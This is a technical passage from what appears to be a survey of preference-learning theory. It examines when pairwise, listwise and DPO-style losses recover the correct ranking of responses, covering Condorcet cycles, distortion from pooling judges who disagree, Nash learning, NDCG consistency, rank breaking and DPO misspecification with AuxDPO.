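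This argument relies on the hardest cases, but the same paper also proves that the usual convex pairwise losses are inconsistent in an easy case, which it calls low-noise. In this case, the net preference for i over k is at least the sum of the net preferences for i over j and j over k, so indirect evidence never contradicts direct evidence. The paper proves that making the target margin depend on the strength of the preference does not help.

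In one of their proofs, 25 per cent of all comparisons favour response 1 over 2, 1 per cent favour 2 over 3, 50 per cent favour 1 over 3, and 24 per cent favour 3 over 1. The best order is 1, 2, 3. However, the scores that minimise the logistic loss are 0 for response 1, −3.26 for response 2 and −0.79 for response 3, which puts response 3 above response 2. Response 2 scores far below response 1 because it loses every comparison with it, while response 3 scores closer to response 1 because it wins about a third of theirs. The comparisons between 2 and 3 all favour 2, but they are too rare to reverse this ranking.

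This failure is consistent with Gao and Zhou's proof that the logistic loss is consistent, because their proof covers a setting where Bradley-Terry always holds. Bradley-Terry does not hold here, since response 1 always beats 2 and 2 always beats 3, but 1 beats 3 only 68 per cent of the time. The failure needs both this misfit and very unequal pair counts, and preference data sets may well have both.

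As a remedy, Duchi and colleagues propose a loss that is linear in the score differences, with a penalty on large scores. Its minimizer ranks each response by its total net preference over the others, which is again a Borda-like rule. The loss is consistent exactly when these totals agree with the majority on every pair. A later version of the work, *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2012), combines partial preferences into a more complete judgment before applying any loss.

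### Does a richer model make the misfit worse?

Some preferences have no consistent order. In a Condorcet cycle, most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess logistic loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features computed by the model fail to distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that are visible through those features but fit no single score. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can expose more cycles and so raise the agreement cost. The same split applies to DPO.

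The main example is a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. If the features do not distinguish the first response from the third, every preference looks like an even split, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best scores are still all equal and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is the same.

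The researchers tested the idea on synthetic data, joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench), using features from pretrained sentence encoders. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which the researchers take as support for a tradeoff.

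If finer features keep all the distinctions of coarser ones, the finer model can still give equal scores to any responses that the coarser model could not separate, so its lowest possible loss on the full population cannot be higher. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from something else, such as limits on the allowed rewards, estimation from a finite sample or imperfect optimization. The theory shows that better features cannot remove a cycle, which agrees with the triangle-curl bound, but it does not show that an unrestricted model would do better with worse features.

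### Pooling people who disagree

A single score can fail to fit the preferences even when every judge follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because an average of several logistic functions is generally not a logistic function of one score difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's identity or an instruction to judge by harmlessness instead of helpfulness. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids students from low-income families. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the others a great deal. Because the loss works as a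 voting rule, judges can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss of welfare. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers one response to another with probability σ(k · (difference in utility)). The constant k measures how sharply users discriminate between responses. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.) The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves.

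Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons understate strong preferences. Take k = 10 and suppose that 4.8 per cent of users have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all others. The remaining users have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. The numbers balance so that every pair of responses splits users 50 to 50. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons contain no trace of this. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

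(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

which is about k/2 for large k. This holds however many users take part.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, they choose the Borda winner, and their distortion lies between about k and k²/4 for large k. With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in k.

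Suppose there are three responses, D, E and F, and k is again 10. A minority of 0.02 per cent has a utility of 1 for E and 0 for D and F. Everyone else has a utility of 0.1 for D, 0 for E and 1 for F. D has about 500 times the average utility of E, and 73 per cent of judgments favour D over E. But because of the minority, E beats F slightly more often than D does (0.025 per cent of the time against 0.022 per cent). If F is common enough in the data, this small difference determines the scores and E ranks above D. The ranking does harm when the model cannot choose F instead. For example, the reference model may almost never write F, and the divergence limit may leave room only to shift probability between D and E. RLHF and DPO will then move nearly all of that probability to E.

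The example is extreme because F has to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as D or E. It depends on a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two distributions are the same, as when the data is sampled from the reference model, and have only the lower bound of roughly k for that case.

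### Nash learning

When no single score fits the preferences, one option is to train without scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats training as a game between two models that must both stay close to the reference model. Each writes a response, and the model whose response judges prefer wins. The trained model is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no permitted opponent can beat it more than half the time.

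With no divergence limit, the equilibrium in the opening example is to always answer A, because A beats both B and C. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, note that such a winner always exists without Condorcet cycles and can exist even with them. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. Any fixed answer would lose to one of the others with probability 2/3, but the mixture wins half its comparisons against every opponent.

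Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, for any reference model, any divergence limit and any way of sampling pairs. Their proof starts from the fact that the model trained by Nash learning wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted model, including the one with the highest average utility. A bound on how far win rates can depart from average utilities then limits how much higher that model's average utility can be.

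These guarantees come with drawbacks. Solving the game requires preference probabilities for pairs of responses that the two models might write, and these must come from a model of pairwise preferences or from new judgments. DPO can work from a fixed set of pairs. The optimization is also harder, since each player's best choice depends on the other's. Finally, the result is a distribution over responses, not a ranking, so when preferences form a cycle, the same prompt can produce two different answers even though most judges would prefer one to the other.

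Nash learning is also less sensitive to the strength of preferences than one might want. It would choose A in the opening example even if judges preferred A to each rival with a probability of only 0.51, and B to C with a probability of 0.99. It also cannot recover information that the comparisons don't contain. When every pair splits users evenly, it is no better able than DPO to identify the response that a small group values highly, so its distortion still grows in proportion to k.

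## Do losses over whole rankings recover the order better?

When developers sample several responses to one prompt, a judge or a scoring model can often rank all of them. Developers must split such a ranking into pairs to use it with a pairwise loss, but a listwise loss uses the whole ranking. Web search researchers built most listwise losses to order documents, and they worked out much of the theory long before anyone fine-tuned language models on preferences. A model trained with a listwise loss still gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a preference cycle. But a listwise loss can change which scores the model learns when no set of scores fits all the preferences, and it may help the model learn more from each ranking.

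### Plackett-Luce, ListMLE and ListNet

The Plackett-Luce model gives each response a weight w = exp(s), where s is its score. The judge picks a response as the best with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next best from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. If responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. The odds that A ranks above B are 4 to 2 whatever else is in the list, so the Bradley-Terry model holds for every pair.

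Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced ListMLE, which minimizes the negative log of this probability. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the model's scores for the responses in the judge's order, the loss is

−Σₖ log( exp(sₖ) / (exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) ), with k running from 1 to n − 1.

With two responses this is the logistic loss.

ListNet (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007, *Learning to Rank*) starts instead from target scores, such as a judge's ratings. It computes one Plackett-Luce distribution from the targets and another from the model's scores, and minimizes the cross-entropy between them. The full version sums over every possible order, which takes 3.6 million terms for ten responses, so the usual version compares only the probabilities of being picked first. Its loss is lowest when the model's scores equal the targets, up to a constant, and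 rises if the model separates the responses further, a property IPO shares by design. Xia and colleagues count this as a defect because the loss then penalizes correct rankings when the scores are too far apart.

We can fine-tune with either loss by taking the scores from the language model. Rafailov and colleagues give a ranking form of DPO, which is the ListMLE loss with implicit rewards as scores. The term β log Z(x) cancels here too. PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) uses the same likelihood with average log probabilities per token as scores, and adds an ordinary language-modelling loss on the top response.

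LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization) covers a range of ranking losses. Its best-known version sums logistic losses over pairs of responses, weighting each pair by how much swapping the two would change a ranking measure. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes Ordinal Preference Optimization as directly optimizing a differentiable version of such a measure. Newer methods apply listwise losses to parts of a response. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), for example, sets separate listwise safety targets for a model's reasoning and for its final answer.

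### Getting the whole order right

Whether a listwise loss is consistent depends on the target chosen. Xia and colleagues use the strictest target, which counts a ranking as right only if it matches the judge's ranking exactly, so one swap at the bottom is as bad as a complete reversal. Under this target, when judges disagree, the best prediction is the most common ranking.

ListMLE and ListNet both provably recover this ranking, given unlimited data and a free choice of scores, under an assumption about the judges. It must be possible to order the responses so that, for any two neighbours in the order, judges are more likely to give any ranking that places the two in that order than the same ranking with the two swapped.

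Plackett-Luce meets this assumption if all the weights differ. The probability of a ranking is the product of the weights divided by the product, over all steps, of the sum of the weights still remaining. Swapping a response with a lower-weight one ranked below it leaves the numerator unchanged but increases some of these sums, so the new ranking is less probable.

Real judges may not meet the theorem's assumption. In the earlier example, two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. The most common ranking is blue, red, green, which also agrees with the majority on every pair. But ListMLE fits weights of about 3.6 to red, 2.2 to blue and 1 to green, so it puts red first, as the Borda count does. The assumption fails because two people rank red above green above blue, while nobody holds the ranking with red and blue swapped. The theorem therefore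 covers a case in which there is little misfit to begin with, and does not show that listwise losses avoid the problems of misfit.

### Getting the top right

The first few results matter most in search, where the usual measure of a ranking is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). A response with rating y has a gain of 2ʸ − 1. The discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is the sum of these gains, each divided by log₂(1 + k), where k is the response's position. NDCG is the DCG divided by the highest DCG that any order of the same responses could reach.

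Suppose A, B and C have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, which give them gains of 3, 1 and 0. The discounts divide the gains at the first, second and third positions by 1, 1.58 and 2.

| Model's order | Pairs in the right order | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 3.63 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 of 3 | 3.50 | 0.96 |
| B, A, C | 2 of 3 | 2.89 | 0.80 |
| C, B, A | 0 of 3 | 2.13 | 0.59 |

The two middle rows have the same pairwise accuracy, but an error at the top lowers NDCG much more than one at the bottom. The gap can be larger in longer lists. If one response in a hundred is good and the model ranks it second, 99 per cent of the relevant pairs are in the right order, yet NDCG is only 0.63. Pu and colleagues prove that with good-or-bad ratings, the same rankings are best under pairwise and listwise measures. They also prove that a small listwise error strongly limits the pairwise error, but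 a small pairwise error only weakly limits the listwise error.

NDCG is easy to handle in theory because each response contributes its gain times a discount that depends only on its position. When judges disagree, the best order therefore sorts responses by their average gain, after dividing each judge's gains by that judge's best possible DCG. One score per response is always enough to produce this order, without any assumptions about the judges. The guarantee requires ratings of individual responses, which a comparison alone does not provide.

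To maximize NDCG, a listwise loss must still rank responses by their average normalized gain. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011) found in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* that several common losses do not. One example is ListNet with raw ratings as target scores. Suppose 45 per cent of judges rate two responses 2 and 0, and the other 55 per cent rate them 0 and 1. After normalization, each judge's favourite has a gain of 1 and the other response has none, so NDCG is highest with the second response on top. But ratings of 2 and 0 give the first response a ListNet target of 88 per cent, while ratings of 0 and 1 give the second a target of only 73 per cent. The first response's average target is therefore 54 per cent, so the model puts it on top however much data it is trained on.

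The fix is to use the normalized gains as the target weights, which then become 45 and 55 per cent. Ravikumar and colleagues show how to make the inconsistent losses consistent, and report that doing so improved rankings on real data. *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* (Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2011) proves more generally that any loss whose minimizer sorts responses by their average weight becomes consistent with NDCG when the normalized gains are the weights.

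One such loss gives each response i a weight aᵢ and sums aᵢ · Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all ordered pairs, including pairs with equal ratings. The function Φ must meet Gao and Zhou's conditions for pairwise losses and also become flat at some positive margin, as a smoothed hinge does. So a pairwise loss can be consistent with NDCG while a listwise one is not, because consistency depends on how the loss turns ratings into weights.

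### Measures that no convex loss can match

Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, prove that no convex loss is consistent with average precision, expected reciprocal rank or pairwise disagreement. Pairwise disagreement is the number of stated preferences that a ranking violates, and is the closest of the three to what ranking error means in preference fine-tuning. Duchi and colleagues had already shown that the usual convex pairwise losses are inconsistent with it, but the newer theorem covers every convex loss, including listwise ones.

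The proof uses the fact that if two sets of scores both come arbitrarily close to the minimum of a convex loss, so does every mixture of the two. Suppose response 1 is above response 2 in one optimal ranking and below it in another. Then some mixture of the corresponding scores ties the two responses. Since the sorting step can break ties either way, there must be optimal rankings in which only other tied responses, if any, come between them.

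Expected reciprocal rank violates this requirement. It models a reader who goes down the list and may stop at each relevant item, and it averages the reciprocal of the stopping position. Suppose 60 per cent of readers want items 1 and 2, 40 per cent want only item 3, and a reader stops at a wanted item half the time. The orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 both score 0.45, while 1, 2, 3 scores 0.44 and 3, 1, 2 scores 0.40. The best orders put item 3 in the middle to serve both groups early, but if items 1 and 2 are tied, item 3 must go above both or below both.

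A language model usually shows a user one response, so this kind of variety within a list matters little for fine-tuning. Pairwise disagreement matters more, and its counterexample is a cycle. Three in ten judgments give the full order 1, 2, 3, and the other seven only rank 3 above 1. The orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are the only optimal ones, so response 2 can come first or last in an optimal ranking. But if response 2 is tied with either of the others, sorting can also produce a worse order.

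The theorem therefore requires a loss to handle every possible pattern of preferences, including cycles. It does not apply under Plackett-Luce, where the logistic loss and ListMLE both recover the order. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* argues similarly that the earlier result on pairwise losses may not be conclusive, because it depends on assumptions about the labels. The theorem also does not cover LiPO's weighted version, because its weights change with the model's current ranking and make the loss non-convex in the scores, but that version may still be inconsistent.

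### Breaking a ranking into pairs

Most preference data sets for DPO contain pairs, even when the data began as rankings. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) calls converting a ranking into pairs a breaking, and describes each breaking by the positions it compares. A breaking can distort the estimated scores even if Plackett-Luce holds exactly, because a response's position in the ranking is also evidence of its quality.

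We can check this by giving responses A, B and C the weights 4, 2 and 1. Out of 105 rankings, we expect 40 to be ABC, 20 ACB, 24 BAC, 6 BCA, 10 CAB and 5 CBA. A is above B in 70 of them and below B in 35, so using all pairs gives odds of exactly 2 for A over B. If we keep only the best and worst responses from each ranking, A beats B 20 times and loses 6 times, which gives odds of 3.33. If we keep only adjacent pairs, A beats B 50 times and loses 29 times, which gives odds of 1.72.

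| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best against each other response | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Worst against each other response | 2.73 | 2.13 | 5.82 |
| Best against worst | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8 |
| Adjacent positions | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that their estimator recovers the items' true weights from all pairs, or from all pairs that include at least one of the top k positions. Adjacent pairs work only if the items' true weights are all equal. In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, Zhao and Xia (2018) show that logistic training recovers the true weights if and only if, for each position, the loss gives equal weight to every pair that matches it with a lower position. This loss weight can differ between positions, so a developer can emphasize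 the top of the list without distorting the scores.

LiPO's weights do not satisfy this condition, because they grow with the difference between two gains. With gains of 3, 1 and 0 for the three positions, the odds of A over B become 2.11 instead of 2, a small error. The other part of LiPO's weight depends on where the model currently ranks the two responses. It is the same whichever wins, so it doesn't change the odds for the pair.

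The condition also depends on the type of noise. Plackett-Luce is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the results. Zhao and Xia prove that if the noise is normal instead, logistic-style training with the normal curve in place of the logistic is consistent only when it uses all pairs with equal weight. Using all pairs with equal weight is therefore the safest choice when the judges' noise is unknown. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) studies the same question for a wider set of noise models.

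This advice assumes that the judge has ranked every response. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows that if the rankings are partial, weighting all the pairs they imply equally can give wrong scores even with unlimited data. The fourth row of the table is an example. When a judge names only the worst of three responses, using both of the preferences this implies exaggerates the gaps, though using both is harmless when the judge names only the best.

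### What best-against-worst pairs do

Many developers keep only the best and worst of several samples, as Meng and colleagues did with five samples per prompt for SimPO. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1, this keeps the order but inflates every gap. The inflated odds are still consistent with each other (3.33 × 2.40 = 8), so they fit a Bradley-Terry model in which each response's score is the log-odds that it ranks first. The training loss can therefore reach its lowest possible value even though the gaps are wrong.

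Under Plackett-Luce, minimizing the logistic loss recovers the correct order for lists of any length. If i is better than k, then i is more often the best of the list and less often the worst, whichever response is at the other end. By Gao and Zhou's slope argument, a minimizer must then give i the higher score.

The inflation grows with the number of samples. Suppose one response has weight 2 and all the others have weight 1. In a list of n responses, best-against-worst pairs favour it by n to 1, so with five samples a true 2 to 1 preference looks like 5 to 1. DPO then amplifies the error. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference model's odds by about 1,000 when the preference odds are 2, and by about 170,000 when they are inflated to 3.33, as for A and B in the three-response example. A larger β can only partly correct this, because the inflation differs between pairs. In the same example,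 it multiplies the log-odds by 1.74 for A and B, but by only 1.26 for B and C.

This analysis concerns judges whose rankings vary. A scoring model of the kind Meng and colleagues used gives the same ranking every time, so there are no true odds to inflate, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however one selects the pairs. In that case, selection changes only which comparisons the fine-tuned model is trained on. The best and worst of five samples usually differ a lot, and the middle three contribute nothing.

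### How much a full ranking adds

Consistency does not determine how many rankings are needed. For rewards that are linear in known features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that under Plackett-Luce, estimates from both the full ranking likelihood and the logistic loss on all pairs converge to the true reward, but the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient. The pairwise loss is less efficient because it treats the pairs from one ranking as independent, although they are not. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that the pairwise estimates still converge because the expected wins in their equations are correct regardless of the dependence between pairs.

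The size of the difference is easy to work out when all n responses are equally good. The Fisher information per ranking, whose inverse gives the variance of the estimated scores in large samples, is then the average of 1 − 1/m over m from 2 to n for the full likelihood, and 3n / (4(n + 1)) for all pairs. One pair chosen at random gives 1 / (2(n − 1)). For five responses, the comparison is as follows:

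| What the loss uses from a ranking of five | Information relative to the full likelihood |
|---|---|
| One random pair | 18% |
| Best against each of the others | 29% |
| Best against worst, after correcting the scale | 80% |
| All ten pairs | 92% |
| The full Plackett-Luce likelihood | 100% |

Using all ten pairs instead of one random pair gives a fivefold gain. Moving from all ten pairs to the full likelihood adds less than a tenth. The high figure for best-against-worst pairs helps explain why a biased method can work well in practice, because ranking one of five responses first and another last is strong evidence about those two. This figure holds only for responses of similar quality. When some are clearly better, the best and worst become predictable, and we learn little from them about the rest.

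In experiments with simulated rankings, too, the full likelihood had little advantage over all pairs. Azari Soufiani and colleagues drew up to 1,000 rankings from Plackett-Luce models and compared maximum likelihood with their own estimator, applied to either all pairs or only adjacent pairs. Using all pairs came as close to the true weights as maximum likelihood did and generally recovered the order slightly better, while using adjacent pairs did worst. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, maximum likelihood did best and all pairs came second. But the "true" weights in that test came from running maximum likelihood on the full data set, which favours maximum likelihood, and the researchers note that Plackett-Luce fits the sushi data poorly.

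### Is the gain from the loss or from the data?

A developer who compares DPO on one pair per prompt with a listwise loss on five ranked responses changes both the loss and the amount of data. Based on the figures above, most of any gain could come from the extra comparisons. A fairer test gives both methods the same rankings and applies the pairwise loss to every pair in them. Scoring all the pairs takes little extra computation, since the model needs to process each response only once.

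Buffoni and colleagues ran a test of this kind on web search, using the same ratings, linear models and smoothed hinge function for every loss. On the Yahoo data, with 30,000 queries, the ordinary pairwise loss reached an NDCG of 0.8332 and their consistent version reached 0.8374, a small but significant improvement. On a second data set, with 1,700 queries, the figures were 0.6670 and 0.6686, and the difference was not significant. They then gave each query equal influence in the ordinary loss and weighted pairs by the difference in their gains. This raised its NDCG on the Yahoo data to 0.8376, about the same as the consistent loss, which reached 0.8370 when queries were balanced in the same way.

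The performance of a listwise loss can also depend on how positions in a ranking are converted into target scores. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, models trained on lists of 15 items had to reproduce the order of new lists exactly. ListMLE succeeded on 92 per cent of them, and ListNet on between 77 and 92 per cent, depending on the conversion formula. A developer who fine-tunes on a scoring model's outputs must also choose how to convert them into targets, because those outputs have no natural scale.

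Fine-tuning on mathematics and programming adds a difficulty, because many responses are simply right or wrong. A ranking of four responses, two of them correct, must put one correct answer above the other for no reason. Xia and colleagues handled tied ratings in search data by picking one of the compatible orders at random, which does no harm on average but adds noise. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) criticizes PRO and LiPO for assuming a total order, and proposes GraphDPO, which trains on a graph of preferences instead. GraphDPO consistently outperformed both pairwise DPO and listwise baselines on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH) and programming tasks (APPS). The additional comparisons could explain its advantage over pairwise DPO, but they less easily explain its advantage over the listwise methods, which suggests that a complete ranking can be the wrong form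 for preferences with many ties.

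## What does DPO learn when the model cannot express the true reward?

Even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and comparisons are unlimited, DPO can rank responses wrongly because the language model cannot express the right scores. DPO's derivation assumes that training can reach any probability distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses to a single prompt, so changing the probability of one response usually changes the probabilities of others.

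Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns in this case. They picture the implicit rewards that a model can express as a surface in the space of all reward functions. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface by choosing the implicit reward that minimizes

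Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability),

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of times that the data compare y and y′ as responses to x.

Pukdee and colleagues found the same kind of compromise for preferences that no score can fit. Here a score does fit the preferences, so a more expressive model would remove the error. It would not remove the error that Wills and colleagues measure with triangle-curl.

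### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. We can call these responses mediocre, good and bad. The model has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. No value of θ matches the true rewards, because putting the mediocre answer above the bad one always puts the good answer below both. The result therefore depends on which comparisons dominate the data. Write u for βθ and n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ for the pair counts. The DPO loss is lowest where

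2n₁₂ · (σ(2u) − 0.269) + n₁₃ · (σ(u) − 0.731) − n₂₃ · (σ(−u) − 0.881) = 0.

The three decimals are the true probabilities that judges prefer 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Solving the equation gives the following results for β = 10, with two-stage training included for comparison:

| Training | βθ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
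| DPO, 100 comparisons of 1 and 3, one of each other pair | 0.911 | 0.364, 0.303, 0.332 | 1.97 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.426 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.01 |
| Two-stage, true reward known | −0.526 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 2.02 |

With the unequal counts, DPO makes the best answer less probable and leaves the model worse than it was before training. The counts need not be this extreme. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction if the data compare answers 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. This could happen in a data set that mostly compares mediocre answers with bad ones and rarely includes a good one.

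More data with the same proportions would not help, since the calculation already uses exact preference probabilities. Better coverage would not help either, because the reference model already gives every answer a probability of one third. Changing the loss does not necessarily help. Gopalan and colleagues found that with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, IPO also lowered the expected reward, as did DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability.

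### Why two-stage training avoids the problem

If the separate reward model in RLHF can express the rewards 2, 3 and 1, it learns them up to a constant, regardless of how often each pair appears. In the second stage, the divergence penalty is zero at θ = 0, where the policy equals the reference model, so the optimum cannot have a lower expected reward than the reference model.

Gopalan and colleagues analyze the second stage with a local approximation, which is accurate when β is large and the model stays close to its starting point. In the example, the derivatives of the three log probabilities at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0. A small θ therefore changes the expected reward by θ · (2 − 3)/3 = −θ/3, while the penalty is about βθ²/3. Reward minus penalty is highest at βθ = −0.5, close to the exact value of −0.526 at β = 10. The pair counts do not affect this result, because each response's reward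 is weighted by the probability that the reference model writes it.

This also suggests that DPO should be safe when the pairs are independent samples from the reference model and the preferences are weak. The projection then becomes a least-squares fit weighted by the reference model's probabilities, and its solution is the same as the local two-stage solution. In the example, equal counts correspond to sampling from the uniform reference model, and dividing all the rewards by ten makes the preferences weak. Both methods then give βθ of about −0.05.

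### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use the local analysis to change the DPO loss. Many different reward functions lead the second stage to the same policy, so DPO does not have to match the true reward exactly. It only has to find a reward that leads to the same policy. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets must satisfy

Σ π_ref(y|x) · δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

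with the sum running over all responses and averaged over prompts. This condition ensures that adding the offsets to the true reward would not change the local two-stage solution.

In the three-response example, the condition requires equal offsets for responses 1 and 2. With an offset of 1.5 for both and none for response 3, the scores become βθ + 1.5, −βθ + 1.5 and 0. At βθ = −0.5 they are 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards minus one. All three preference probabilities then fit exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the fitted θ.

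For a language model, AuxDPO trains two offsets per preference pair along with the weights, and replaces the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with AuxDPO reserved up to 81 GiB of memory per GPU, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They trained on either part of the benchmark itself or UltraFeedback, a general preference data set. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 25.4 per cent of them correctly before preference training, and did better after every method:

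| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Accuracy here is how often a model gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The gaps were largest on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, after training on UltraFeedback. In that setting, DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by 14 per cent relative to the model before training, and AuxDPO raised it by 43 per cent. For Qwen3, DPO lowered accuracy by 8 per cent and AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent. However, IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

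### How far the analysis reaches

In the example, DPO also fails at smaller values of β. The implicit rewards are proportional to θ, so the optimal βθ is the same for every β. At β = 0.1, a more typical value, DPO gives the mediocre answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time with the unequal counts and the good answer 98.6 per cent of the time with equal counts.

AuxDPO, however, depends on the local approximation. At β = 1, it still gives θ = −0.5, which is in the right direction but only about half as far as the exact two-stage solution near θ = −1. Its expected reward is 2.20, compared with 2.42 for the exact solution.

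It is less clear how far the example applies to large networks. An 8-billion-parameter model cannot express every reward over all possible texts, but it may well be able to fit any margins on its training pairs. The version of UltraFeedback used has about 340,000 pairs, so there are about 680,000 offsets, while the condition on them contains one equation for each of the 8 billion weights. When the sum runs only over the training responses, these equations will usually have no solution except zero offsets. The implementation avoids this trivial solution by keeping the offsets away from zero, so they no longer do quite what the theory describes. They may instead act as a regularizer by supplying part of each pair's margin, so that the weights have to change less.

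An experiment with frozen layers gives the theory some support. Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last quarter, half or three quarters of a model's layers, only its last layer, or a small set of added weights. AuxDPO had a clear advantage in the most restricted settings, as expected if limited models cause the problem. But it also did better when every weight was trainable. None of the language model experiments included two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO performs nearly as well as that method.

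### When DPO has the advantage

Two-stage training can suffer from the same limitation if its reward model is too weak. Suppose the reward model in the example can only express rewards of the form u, −u and 0. With the unequal counts, it learns 0.911, −0.911 and 0, and the second stage faithfully optimizes this wrong reward. Limiting either model, or both, gives these expected rewards at β = 10:

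| Reward model | Language model | Two-stage | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Unrestricted | Limited | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| Limited | Unrestricted | 1.97 | 2.07 |
| Limited | Limited in the same way | 1.97 | 1.97 |

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that this pattern holds generally under exact optimization with unlimited data, when performance is measured as the true reward minus the divergence penalty. Two-stage training is at least as good as DPO when only the language model is limited, and DPO is at least as good when only the reward model is. If both are limited in different ways, either method can perform better. In their analysis, online DPO, which collects preferences on the model's current responses during training, can beat both methods when the language model and reward model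 have the same limits, but it cannot always close the gap with two-stage training when only the language model is limited.

They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on the safety data set PKU-SafeRLHF, using another model of the same size as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers, two-stage training beat online DPO. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO won. Online DPO also won when they limited both models, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. They give the same explanation for an early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO beat PPO, since the reward model there was small and briefly trained.

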